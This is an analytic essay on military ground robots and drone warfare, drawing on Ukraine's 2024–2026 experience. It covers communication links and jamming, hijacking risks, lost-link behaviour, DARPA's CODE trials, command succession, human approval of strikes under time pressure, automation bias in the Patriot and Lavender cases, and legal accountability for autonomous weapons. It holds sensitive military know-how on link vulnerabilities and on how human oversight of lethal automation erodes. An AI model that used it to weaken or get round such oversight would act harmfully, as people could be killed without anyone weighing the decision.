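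Nobody at Lyptsi had to follow a sergeant across open ground, but somebody still had to send the mine-clearing vehicles ahead of the others and stop a machine gun before another robot drove into its fire. The pilots timed their actions by hand, so this work must have gone to them and to whoever was directing them. The accounts do not mention any software that took it over. Most likely, the junior leader's tactical job moved back to the operators' positions, where several people may have shared it, while the job of looking after frightened soldiers under fire largely disappeared from that attack.

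The sergeant's job did not disappear from the brigade. Robots can clear a position, but in 2024 soldiers usually had to go and hold it afterwards, and they would have needed a sergeant like any other soldiers.

### Operation Vivaldi

By 2026 Ukrainian units were using robots alongside infantry in larger attacks. In September, Ukraine revealed Operation Vivaldi, a campaign by its 3rd Corps to push Russian forces back around Lyman in the east. Ground robots scouted, laid and cleared mines, carried supplies, evacuated the wounded, fired grenade launchers and blew themselves up next to Russian positions. Heavy bomber drones carried some of the robots to the enemy's flanks and rear.

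Much of this comes from the corps itself, which released videos of its robots carrying supplies, supporting infantry and breaching obstacles. Its commander also described Russian units that "lost control and surrendered in groups". The corps has an incentive to publicize its successes, and a video of a robot opening a lane through a minefield does not show how many got stuck on the way. Ryan thinks the operation disrupted a Russian attempt to encircle Ukraine's main defensive line in the region, but the corps also struck Russian fuel pipelines and depots with drones, so any disruption was not due to the ground robots alone.

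Some of the new tactics need more people per robot, at least for a while. When a bomber drone delivers a ground robot, one crew flies the drone and another person takes over the robot once it lands. They have to agree on where and when to put it down, and if the robot lands on its side, they have wasted the trip. The corps also needed people to place and maintain the radio beacons it used to keep its drones flying through jamming.

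President Zelenskyy ordered 50,000 ground robots for the armed forces in April 2026. If a tenth of them were working at any moment, with one operator each, Ukraine would need 5,000 operators on duty, or 10,000 to cover two shifts. It would need fewer if many of the robots were small bombs on wheels, since one operator can use up several in a day, and more if many carried guns and needed a second person to aim.

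The evidence from Vivaldi suggests that robots are added alongside junior leaders more than they replace them. Ryan stresses that the robots worked with infantry and did not replace ordinary combined attacks. Breaching robots fitted into the sequence armies already teach: suppress the enemy, hide behind smoke, secure the area, open the obstacle and assault. In such an attack, an infantry platoon's lieutenant and sergeants still have soldiers to lead through the gap, so they presumably kept their posts.

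Different people may now control the robots that support them. The 3rd Corps reorganized its command and control before the offensive, but Ryan does not describe the new arrangement or say where the commanders were or how many operators there were. If the operators belong to the platoon, its lieutenant has more to direct than before. If they belong to a separate robot unit further back, the lieutenant has to request a breaching vehicle, as platoons have long requested artillery, and someone else may decide that another platoon needs it more.

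## What happens when the link to the command centre fails

A platoon leader who asks a robot unit further back for a breaching vehicle depends on the radios, cables and satellites that connect that unit to the vehicle. These links must carry orders to the robot and send back a picture so the operator can see what happened. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, considers communication the hardest problem with ground robots. In Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine's 25,000 combat robots isn't hardware*, he says a robot that loses its control link either stops or moves out of control, and the enemy can then easily destroy it.

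### An order's journey to the robot and back

Suppose an operator 15 km behind the front sees a shell crater on the screen and steers left. The console turns the joystick movement into a short digital message, which goes by cable to an antenna and then by radio or satellite to the robot. The robot's computer checks that the message comes from its own controller, then turns the wheels. The robot's camera sends video back to the operator. Video needs nearly all of the link's capacity and steering commands need very little, so when the link weakens, the operator usually loses the picture first and has to steer without it.

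Hills, buildings and trees block radio signals, and a robot's antenna is close to the ground. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine, used a robot to inspect bombs in Afghanistan in 2013. He writes for the Modern War Institute that his team's missions failed most often because the robot lost contact after going behind a building or into a ditch, and that someone then had to walk up to the bomb.

Raising one antenna helps a great deal, because from a height of 150 metres the horizon is about 44 km away. *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots* (Pultarova, 2025) describes Ukrainian developers who lift a signal repeater to that height on a tethered drone. The think tank CEPA visited a robot company in Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade that uses a mesh network, in which each radio relays messages for the others.

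| Link | Reported range | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Direct radio, US trial vehicles in 2020 | 1–2 km on flat ground | Military Times |
| Direct radio, Ukraine in 2025 | A couple of kilometres | Pultarova |
| Mesh network, 92nd Brigade | About 7 km | CEPA |
| The same brigade, with a transmitter on a small aircraft | 30 km | CEPA |
| Repeater on a tethered drone | More than 40 km | Pultarova |

The last figure comes from the repeater's developers. Every relay also gives the enemy another target to shoot down, and it can delay the video. A developer quoted in TechUkraine's *Lanka Robotics* says a delay of one or two seconds can be enough to lose a vehicle. At 10 km/h, a robot travels 5.6 metres in two seconds, so it may already have driven into a ditch by the time the operator sees the ditch on screen.

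A satellite terminal on the robot can maintain a link beyond the horizon. Most of Ukraine's terminals use Starlink, the internet service of the American company SpaceX. But according to Pultarova, a terminal near the front may get only 10 megabits per second, and the poor video limits robots to about 10 km/h. At that speed, a robot needs two hours to cross the 20 km zone where enemy drones search for targets. Rain, tree cover and the vehicle's shaking weaken the signal further.

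The commander of the 92nd Brigade's robot company once helped another unit guide a robot carrying a wounded soldier, with Starlink as its only connection. The connection dropped every five metres, he told CEPA, and the 1.7 km trip took two and a half hours. He guessed that 95 of 100 such trips would fail.

An enemy can also jam the link by transmitting noise on the same frequency, and an army's own jammers sometimes block its robots' links by accident. Starlink was long difficult to jam. But in 2026 Beskrestnov identified a Russian system on six trailers that disrupts it over up to 20 square kilometres, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia using electronic warfare against Starlink satellite communications*. Starlink terminals need GPS to find their position, so heavy GPS jamming can also cut the satellite link.

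Some robots are controlled through an optical fibre that they unroll behind them, which jamming does not affect. Ukraine tested seven such ground robots in spring 2025. They withstood jamming but stalled when the fibre caught on debris and plants, according to Euromaidan Press' *TWZ* (2025). Blast and shrapnel can cut the fibre, and its length limits the robot's range, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026).

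### Satellites that somebody else controls

A satellite link can fail without enemy action. In July 2025, a software fault took Starlink down along Ukraine's entire front for almost two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *Pana de rețea globală a Starlink a afectat comunicațiile militare ucrainene*.

The provider can also block users deliberately. In February 2026, SpaceX shut off unregistered terminals in Ukraine, including thousands that Russian forces had smuggled in. The Insider's *Robots in arms* reports that Russian forces went back to controlling their robots by radio, that the robots regularly lost contact in low ground, and that some operators had to stay beside their machines. Technicians who climbed towers to put up relays became targets for Ukrainian drones, according to WSFL's *Elon Musk flipped a switch*.

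Ukraine then had similar trouble with Starshield, the military version of Starlink. On 14 October 2026, Starshield terminals began to lose their connection above about 160 km/h. UNN's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine explained how restrictions on Starlink's operation* (2026) reports gaps of 10 to 20 seconds even at 110 to 120 km/h, long enough for a drone to fly 300 to 670 metres without control. *Day without Starlink on front line gave Russians "day off"* reports that one commander lost dozens of attack drones, worth more than $1 million, and suspended almost all operations for nearly three days.

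Service recovered on 24 October, but drone units have reported the same speed limit over Russian-occupied areas since 10 November. Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on* reports that the limit was still in place in late November, and that neither SpaceX nor the US government had admitted responsibility. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that SpaceX told Ukraine there were no restrictions and blamed a technical problem.

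Ground robots are too slow for a 160 km/h limit to matter, although tv3.lt's *„Tai prilygsta branduoliniam smūgiui“* reports that their operators also had problems in October. A complete shutdown would affect them much more. A possible precedent came in September 2022, when Ukrainian troops lost Starlink during an advance and failed to surround a Russian position. According to Mint's *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*, three people told Reuters that Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, ordered the cut, but SpaceX calls the Reuters report inaccurate.

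The best protection is to have several kinds of link. One of the 92nd Brigade's robots has 16 connection points and switches automatically to whichever works best. But the alternatives to Starlink all have drawbacks. Mobile phone networks cover only some areas and are easier to jam. An Israeli satellite service that some Ukrainian teams use needs specialists present during the mission.

### Capture and hijacking

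A jammer blocks messages between a robot and its operator, while a hijacker sends the robot false orders or the operator false pictures. To prevent hijacking, designers can attach a code to each message that only someone with a secret key could have calculated. They can also number the messages so that an enemy cannot record a genuine "turn left" and send it again later. Neither measure helps against jamming, because the robot cannot check a message it doesn't receive.

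Capturing a robot may be easier than breaking its encryption. A vehicle stuck in a ditch contains its keys, its maps and perhaps the route back to its launch point. If all the robots in a company share one key, whoever opens that vehicle may be able to command the rest, whereas separate keys would limit the enemy to controlling one. The operator could order a captured robot to erase its memory, but only over a working link. The robot could instead erase its memory automatically after an hour without contact, but this would also make it useless if it had only lost its signal behind a hill.

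In 2020, Coffman, who then ran the US Army's combat vehicle projects, told Military Times that an enemy soldier could not climb onto one of the Army's test vehicles and fire the machine gun, because the gun was built for remote control. This design does not protect the vehicle's radio or maps.

An enemy can also mislead a robot without breaking any code, by transmitting false GPS signals. The robot then drives to the wrong place and reports that it has arrived. Checking the robot's GPS position against landmarks would reveal the error, and Ukrainian operators already steer by trees, towers and roads because jamming often cuts off GPS. The operators and developers quoted by CEPA and Pultarova complain about weak connections, not stolen robots. Hijacking therefore seems the smaller problem for now, though an army that had lost robots this way would have good reason not to disclose it.

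### What a robot can do without contact

Suppose a robot is carrying ammunition at 10 km/h to four soldiers in a farmhouse cellar 5 km away. A second robot follows ten minutes behind on the same track. After 3 km, the first robot loses contact with the command centre.

The robot could stop, which is the simplest response and means it will not run anyone over. But if it lost contact by driving into a dip 50 metres wide, driving on would have restored the link within 18 seconds. Instead it may stay there until a drone finds it, and it also blocks the track for the second robot.

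The robot could return to the last place where the link worked, which is an option in Lanka Robotics' navigation software. The operator could then try another route. On the way back, however, the robot may meet the second one head-on, drive over mines that the enemy has dropped since it passed, or lead an enemy drone towards the launch point.

If the robot continues to the farmhouse after the link fails, the soldiers there may get their ammunition on time. But they may have left ten minutes ago, and enemy soldiers may now be in the cellar. In that case, the operator would know but could not redirect the robot, and it would deliver the ammunition to the enemy.

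A stored plan can combine these responses. The robot might drive on for 30 seconds, go back to the last point of contact if that doesn't restore the link, wait under trees for 20 minutes and then return by another track. This covers more situations, but only those somebody foresaw. The operator also no longer knows which step the robot has reached, and an enemy who has seen three robots wait under the same trees could mine the spot.

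The best response depends on why the link failed. The robot should drive on if it loses the signal in a dip, but it should probably back away from a jammer. If the 20 square kilometres covered by the Russian jammer form a circle, the area is about 5 km across, and the robot would need half an hour to drive through it. The robot's receiver can often detect the difference, because a jammer raises the background noise, while a hill only weakens the signal. But the robot may not be able to distinguish a satellite outage from a missile strike on the command centre, because the signal stops in both cases.

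### DARPA's CODE trials

In its CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) programme, DARPA spent several years on aircraft that could keep working together after losing contact with their commander. At the time, every drone needed at least one operator, and a drone that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission, according to DARPA (2019).

DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. One mission commander gave objectives to up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft, and supervised them at first. The testers then cut communications and GPS for long periods. The aircraft shared information, divided up the work, and searched for and attacked simulated targets, including some that appeared without warning.

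In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six real aircraft and up to 14 simulated ones flew four missions. The team in the operations centre switched on virtual targets, threats and countermeasures to test the aircraft. DARPA reported that the aircraft achieved their objectives even without communications or GPS. The commander could also choose from stored tactics, as in the RISE system.

DARPA published no figures for targets missed or wrongly attacked. The real aircraft had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft the software was meant for, and the air defences were simulated. Aircraft also face an easier task than ground robots because the sky has no obstacles like ditches or fallen trees. But the CODE aircraft needed to exchange only a little data with each other, and this should also be true of ground robots. Vehicles 200 metres apart can exchange that data with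 much weaker radios than they need to reach a command centre 15 km away.

According to DARPA, the aircraft "retained mission plan intent" when they were cut off. They found new ways to reach their objectives, which is part of what mission command requires of a subordinate. CODE is therefore evidence that a team can keep working without the link. But DARPA does not describe a test in which the objective itself stopped making sense, like the delivery to the abandoned farmhouse, so CODE provides no evidence that a team can tell when to stop.

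### Supervising closely or delegating beforehand

A commander who approves every movement can correct mistakes early, but the robots may have no instructions when the link fails. Russian infantry had a similar problem in February 2026. Ukraine's Joint Forces Group said that after the Starlink shutdown, Russian forces could no longer use drones to stay in real-time contact with small assault groups, according to UNN's *Starlink shutdown paralyzed key tactic of Russian troops*. These groups had relied on live video and remote control for coordination, according to United24 Media, and bad weather made the problem worse. The claim about the shutdown comes from Russia's enemy. It also implies that close control had worked well enough, while the link lasted, to become an important tactic.

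A commander can do without the link only if he or she delegated before it failed. Besides the limits set in advance that Petraeus and Flanagan propose, the robots must be given the purpose of the mission and a place to go to regain contact. Whether they may also fire without contact is a legal and moral question as well as a technical one.

The order should also expire after a set period of silence. At 10 km/h, a team with a 30-minute limit can travel 5 km on a mistaken order. A five-minute limit reduces that to about 800 metres, but the team would not have time to get past the Russian jammer. A longer limit makes more sense for supply vehicles on a quiet road than for armed ones near a village.

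Mission command works in much the same way for human leaders, but a lieutenant who has worked for a captain for a year can often guess what the captain would want, while a robot has only its stored instructions. *Commanding the Swarm*, which the think tank CNAS published in 2015, also predicted that people would command robots at the mission level, but because of the number of robots rather than lost links.

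A reliable link can also hide poor delegation. If a captain answers 40 questions from the robots in every exercise, nobody finds out what the robots would have done without an answer. Testers could cut the link at random moments and check whether each team still served the captain's purpose. They should not warn the captain, because a captain who expects the cut will write a more careful order than usual.

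### The command centre as a target

Ukrainian drones strike command centres up to 200 km behind the front line, according to Cook. Radio transmissions, parked vehicles, warm generators and people coming and going can reveal a command centre. Putting the antennas away from the building helps, but the cables still lead to it. Ryan writes that during Operation Vivaldi, Ukraine's 3rd Corps flew ground robots behind Russian positions, partly to suppress the centres from which Russian crews controlled their drones.

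One strike can also leave many teams without a commander. Suppose the enemy has a 10 per cent chance each day of destroying any given command post. If one post directs nine teams, there is a 10 per cent chance that all nine lose their commander that day. If three posts direct three teams each, and the strikes are independent, the chance of losing all nine falls to 0.1 per cent, but the chance of losing at least one post rises to 27 per cent. The average number of teams that lose their commander is the same. Splitting up the command post therefore makes losses smaller but more frequent, unless the smaller posts are also harder to find.

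### Who takes over

When a squad leader dies, a team leader in the same fight takes over. In a command centre, the natural successor is the officer at the next desk, but a missile that kills the commander will probably kill that officer too. An army therefore needs a successor somewhere else, with up-to-date maps, the commander's latest orders and the keys needed to control the robots.

The successor also has to know when to take over. If the rule is ten minutes of silence, the first commander may be alive and only cut off, and two people could then be giving orders to the same robots. One solution is to number each change of command and have robots ignore orders from anyone with a lower number, but robots that have not heard about the change would still obey the old commander. The procedure must also be hard to fake, because a hijacker could use it to take over the whole force.

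The new commander then has more to do. In the earlier queueing model, when an officer with three teams in contact takes over another three, the average wait for help rises from 0.6 to 2.3 minutes. If some of the robots have stored plans that let them hide and wait, the officer can deal with the others first.

### Senior officers who can see the squads

A general who can watch a squad on live video may be tempted to tell it which door to use. Distance made such direct control difficult in Moltke's time. It is even easier with robots than with soldiers, because a robot does not object and the lieutenant may not find out that someone else has moved it.

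The general's view from above may show an enemy behind the farmhouse that the squad cannot see, but not that the machine-gunner is on the last belt of ammunition or that the sergeant has already sent two soldiers round the back. The picture may also be several seconds old. If generals step in often, lieutenants will learn to wait for permission, and will still wait for it when the link fails.

A general who notices a tank behind the hill should report it, and it would be safer to let the lieutenant decide what to do about it. With robots, software could send every order from a senior officer through the lieutenant's screen, which would at least prevent two people from unknowingly steering the same vehicle.

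It is hard to say how common such interference is, because the Ukrainian accounts of Russian assault groups do not give the rank of the officers who guided them. They may have been the groups' own commanders, who were entitled to direct them. An army could measure such interference by recording how often anyone above a captain gives orders directly to a squad during an exercise.

### Smaller headquarters

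A headquarters with fewer officers is harder to find because it needs less equipment, sends out fewer signals and can spread out more easily. War on the Rocks argues that AI could take over much of a military staff's routine work, such as collecting data, preparing briefings and keeping estimates up to date. In June 2026, the US Defense Department launched Agent Network, a system that turns intelligence and operational data into options within seconds and leaves the choice of targets to people.

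The article proposes cutting mainly the people who produce information and keeping most of those who coordinate the work, check the machine's output and answer for the result. Cutting too deeply would remove the redundancy that lets a staff cope when a network link breaks or a section head dies during a crisis. If two officers know the plan for artillery support, the second can carry on after the first is killed. Officers who always plan with software may also lose the ability to plan without it, and would find this out when the network failed.

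War on the Rocks proposes testing new staff designs in one headquarters. The trial should include removing a section head without warning and disconnecting the software for a day. It should also measure radio traffic, because a headquarters that splits into four small posts has to use radio or cable for conversations that officers used to have across a table. The added radio traffic could offset some of the reduction in signals.

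If software lets 12 officers do the work of 24, the army could send the other 12 to other units or have them run a second headquarters several kilometres away. Running a second headquarters would save no staff, but the robots would still have a commander if a missile hit the first headquarters.

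## Who decides to fire and who answers for it

Someone in whichever headquarters directs the robots may have to approve their shots, and someone will have to answer for it if the robots kill the wrong people. A sergeant who tells a machine-gunner to fire can see the target, and he usually both approves the shot and answers for it. An officer commanding a dozen armed unmanned teams may have to answer for decisions he or she barely had time to make.

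### The Pentagon's rule on human judgement

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, but a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. People who authorize, direct or operate such weapons must take appropriate care and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement.

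Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development starts, and three officials must also approve them before troops receive them. Some supervised defensive weapons can skip this review if they fire only at objects, such as incoming missiles. A gun that protects a robot convoy from drones could therefore skip it, but not one that selects enemy soldiers by itself. The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons. It might therefore not cover planning software that chose a platoon's route in place of the lieutenant, even if the route determined who came within range of the platoon's guns.

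Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to ethical, legal and accountability concerns, and noted that it did not radically change the original 2012 policy. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive by 3 September (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It is unclear whether the department met that deadline, so the 2023 text may no longer be current.

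The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, interprets Trump's memorandum as making the military chain of command, rather than an outside regulator, accountable for its use of AI. But the memorandum's clause on commanders concerns privacy and civil liberties, and does not establish who is accountable for a mistaken strike.

The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new doctrine describes possible future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements can both be true because the official was describing present practice.

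The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and make it more specific. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's draft defence bill would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target and collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds. Leaders of the House and Senate committees were still negotiating the final bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

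### Duties of the people who plan an attack

Whatever the Pentagon's policy, American officers must also obey the law of war. The most detailed statement of their duties in attack is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Ukraine and Russia have both joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts many of the same duties as customary law. Those who plan or decide on an attack must:

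- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one;
- choose weapons and tactics that keep harm to civilians to a minimum;
- call off the plan if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage;
- warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it.

They or the people carrying out the attack must also cancel or suspend it if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Article 41 protects enemies who are surrendering or too badly wounded to defend themselves.

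Suppose a robot team asks to destroy a lorry parked beside a farmhouse. Software may be able to identify the lorry and estimate the blast, but whoever weighs the harm against the advantage also needs to know whether a family is in the house and how much the lorry matters to the captain's plan. Destroying it may be worth more risk if it carries the only bridging equipment in the area than if it carries food for a field kitchen.

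The word "feasible" allows for the pressure of battle. A lieutenant who has five seconds before a machine gun opens fire does not have to study photographs. If an army gives one officer so many teams that no request gets more than a few seconds, it has a weaker excuse, because it created that pressure when it designed the unit.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The closest thing to a forum for negotiating one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which 128 countries restrict arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Those countries held their seventh review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026.

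Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and the convention works by consensus. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots' as 128 States delay* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several meetings. Ukraine, which depends on armed robots more than most countries, was among those that supported or would have accepted a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

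The countries reached a compromise early on 21 November. Government experts now have two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. Under such a treaty, a robot platoon might still choose which tanks to fire at but would be barred from choosing which soldiers to shoot. Until at least 2028, armies will have to rely on the general law of war and their own policies.

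### Twelve teams and 75 seconds

If an army requires a human to approve each strike, more requests leave less time for each decision. An officer supervising 12 armed teams, each requesting permission to strike once every 15 minutes, would receive 48 requests an hour and have an average of 75 seconds to decide on each.

The officer has the full 75 seconds for each request only if he or she does nothing else, such as reporting to the captain, moving a team or helping one that is stuck. The workload studies suggest that the officer should be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, which would leave about 52 seconds for each request.

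One of the teams reports four men carrying long objects beside a culvert under a supply road. The software labels the objects as rocket launchers. A careful officer would look at a wider image, replay the last minute of video, check for friendly patrols, find out who lives in the house 40 metres away, and consider whether to wait or use a smaller weapon. If each check takes 20 seconds, the decision takes 100 seconds, and by then the next request will have been waiting for 25 seconds.

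The men also keep walking. At 5 km/h, they cover just over 100 metres in 75 seconds, so they may have reached the house by the time the officer approves the strike. Requests will arrive unevenly. If four teams see the same men from different sides, the officer may get four requests at once and approve two strikes on them.

The officer can keep up by skipping checks, and may be tempted to skip those that usually find nothing, such as looking for people in the house. If the software has been right all morning, the officer may soon check only that it has labeled the target "rocket launcher".

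### Automation bias and the Patriot shootings

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the events that mattered. Students with an aid that was usually right caught only 59 per cent of the events it failed to flag. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges showed to be wrong, they followed it about two-thirds of the time. The students had nothing at stake, but they did have accurate gauges, whereas an officer looking at a blurred image may not have reliable information to check the aid against.

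American soldiers made similar mistakes with live missiles in 2003. The Patriot is an air-defence system whose computer tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an enemy missile homing in on its radar. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. The British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and that the crew's training had not prepared them to recognise false alarms.

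On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Scharre's account in *Army of None* (2018), the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without meaning to fire yet, but the system was in automatic mode and launched as soon as it could. People had approved the machine's mistake in the Tornado's case, whereas here they unknowingly allowed the system to act on one.

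The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot crews worked with a largely automatic system and had learned in training to trust its software. It recommended that operators be more involved. It also noted that the batteries had watched so many allied flights that even a very rare error was likely to kill somebody. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootings, argued that supervising an automated weapon takes more expertise than the Army's drills had given its crews.

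Human checking can also introduce mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. An officer who overrules good software on a hunch could kill as many people as one who approves everything it recommends.

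### When approval stops being judgement

To judge a strike, the officer needs information besides the software's recommendation, enough time to consider it, and the freedom to refuse. An officer who sees only the label "rocket launcher" has no basis for disagreeing with it. An officer who must explain every refusal to an impatient colonel, but never an approval, will soon refuse less often.

Better software makes the officer's contribution harder to assess. If 95 per cent of the requests are sound, an eight-hour shift of 384 requests contains about 19 bad ones. An officer who catches 80 per cent of those lets four through, while one who catches 20 per cent lets 15 through. If 99 per cent are sound, there are only about four bad requests, or one every two hours. Even an officer who approves everything will then have a record that looks excellent, despite having stopped no bad requests.

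The number of refusals is a poor test of the officer's judgement, because a low number may mean good software or an inattentive officer. A better test would be to plant bad requests in an exercise, about one among the 48 requests the officer receives each hour, and count how many the officer catches. The testers could then shorten the time per request from 75 seconds to 50 and then to 25. If the officer catches most of the bad requests at 75 seconds but few at 50, an army that wants human judgement has to allow more than 50 seconds per request.

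In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who described a system called Lavender, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, a rate at which one person could approve about 180 an hour. By their accounts, the officers mainly checked that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence.

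It also matters what the robot does when an officer doesn't answer its request to fire. If unanswered requests expire, overloading the officer causes delay. The most automated drones in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment instead fired unless somebody objected within 30 seconds. Under that rule, when the officer is overloaded, strikes go ahead without anyone having considered them.

### Why command responsibility fits a robot badly

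When human soldiers commit a war crime, a court can sometimes convict their commander as well. Under command responsibility, a superior is criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that he or she culpably failed to prevent or punish. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, defines this responsibility most fully. The court's judges have divided the part on military commanders into six elements.

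| What prosecutors must prove | With human soldiers | With robots |
|---|---|---|
| Forces committed a crime that the court can try | A soldier shoots a prisoner | A robot has no criminal intent, and the court can try only people |
| The accused was a military commander, or effectively acted as one | A lieutenant or captain | The officer who directs the robots |
| The accused had effective control of the forces | The officer can give orders and have offenders punished | The officer may be able to stop the robot, unless the link is down, but cannot punish it |
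| The accused knew, or should have known, of the crimes | The officer heard the shots, or ignored reports | The officer may know that the software makes errors, but not that it will make this one |
| The accused failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them | The officer did not stop the soldier or call the military police | The officer could have switched the robot off or reported the fault, but there is no offender to hand over |
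| The crimes resulted from the failure to exercise proper control | Poor discipline led to the killing | Poor supervision may have led to the death |

A robot does not meet the test, because the court has jurisdiction only over natural persons and most war crimes require intent and knowledge. If the robot committed no crime, its commander cannot have failed to prevent or punish one, however careless he or she was. Punishing the robot would also achieve nothing, because scrapping it or deleting its software would not make it suffer or deter other machines.

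Additional Protocol I has the same difficulty, because Articles 86 and 87 assume that the subordinate is a person who can learn a rule and break it. Article 86 does not excuse superiors for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen, and did not do everything feasible to prevent or repress it. Article 87 requires commanders to make sure that their troops know the rules, and to stop and report breaches.

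The doctrine still applies to the people in a robot unit. If an operator deliberately drives an armed vehicle at prisoners and the lieutenant does nothing, the lieutenant may be liable for the operator's crime. A robot platoon with two operators per vehicle has many such subordinates, but an officer who directs 12 teams alone has none. This form of liability would therefore mostly disappear where one person controls the most firepower.

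Distance can also make it harder to hold a commander responsible, even when the soldiers are human. In 2018 the court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. One reason was that the trial judges had not properly considered the limits on a remote commander's ability to investigate troops in another country. A lieutenant in a bunker 15 km from the platoon might make the same argument, although live video of the soldiers would weaken it.

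### Who can still be liable

People can be liable for their own acts even when the doctrine of command responsibility doesn't apply. An officer who sends robots to kill everyone in a village is a murderer, just like one who shells it, because the robots are the weapon. Liability is harder to decide in cases of carelessness.

Suppose the officer approves the strike, two of the four men at the culvert die, and all four turn out to be farm workers with irrigation pipes. Who answers for the deaths depends on what an inquiry finds.

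| What the inquiry finds | Who could answer, and for what |
|---|---|
| The officer saw that the men were farm workers and approved the strike anyway | The officer, for a war crime |
| The officer never opened the image | The officer, probably for neglect of duty. A war crime would be harder to prove |
| The captain knew that the officer was approving requests unread, and added three more teams | The captain, for his or her own neglect. Command responsibility would apply only if the officer committed a crime |
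| The manufacturer knew that its software confused pipes with launchers, and hid it | The company and the staff who hid it, for fraud or negligence |
| Everybody followed sound procedures, and the software made an error that nobody had foreseen | Probably no individual. The state might pay compensation |

The Rome Statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, so an officer who honestly mistook the pipes for launchers has not committed that crime. Approving a strike without looking is somewhere between a mistake and an intentional attack. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough to convict in some cases, and national military law can punish simple negligence. An American officer could face a court martial for dereliction of duty, though the penalty would be far lighter than for murder.

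Superiors answer for their own decisions, such as judging that one officer could handle 12 teams, signing off the tests, or sending the unit to a farming district in the irrigation season. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also obliges its parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful before they use it. All of this happens months before the strike and far from the culvert, so an inquiry that begins with the strike may never examine it.

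Victims have little chance of winning a case against a manufacturer in American courts. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the US government and companies involved in the cruiser's air-defence system, and an appeals court dismissed their case in 1992. Contractors that build military equipment to the government's specifications have further protection.

The state is often the only party able to pay, and it is responsible for unlawful acts by its armed forces even if no court convicts anyone. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability. If the people at the culvert all took proper precautions, the strike might be a lawful mistake, and the families would depend on the government's goodwill for compensation.

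### The responsibility gap

The last row of the table describes what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes wrongful harm and no person can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the principle that people are responsible for something only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. Programmers used to write each step a machine would take, but a machine that learns develops rules that its makers did not write and often cannot read, and it may keep changing after delivery. Neither the maker nor the user can then predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

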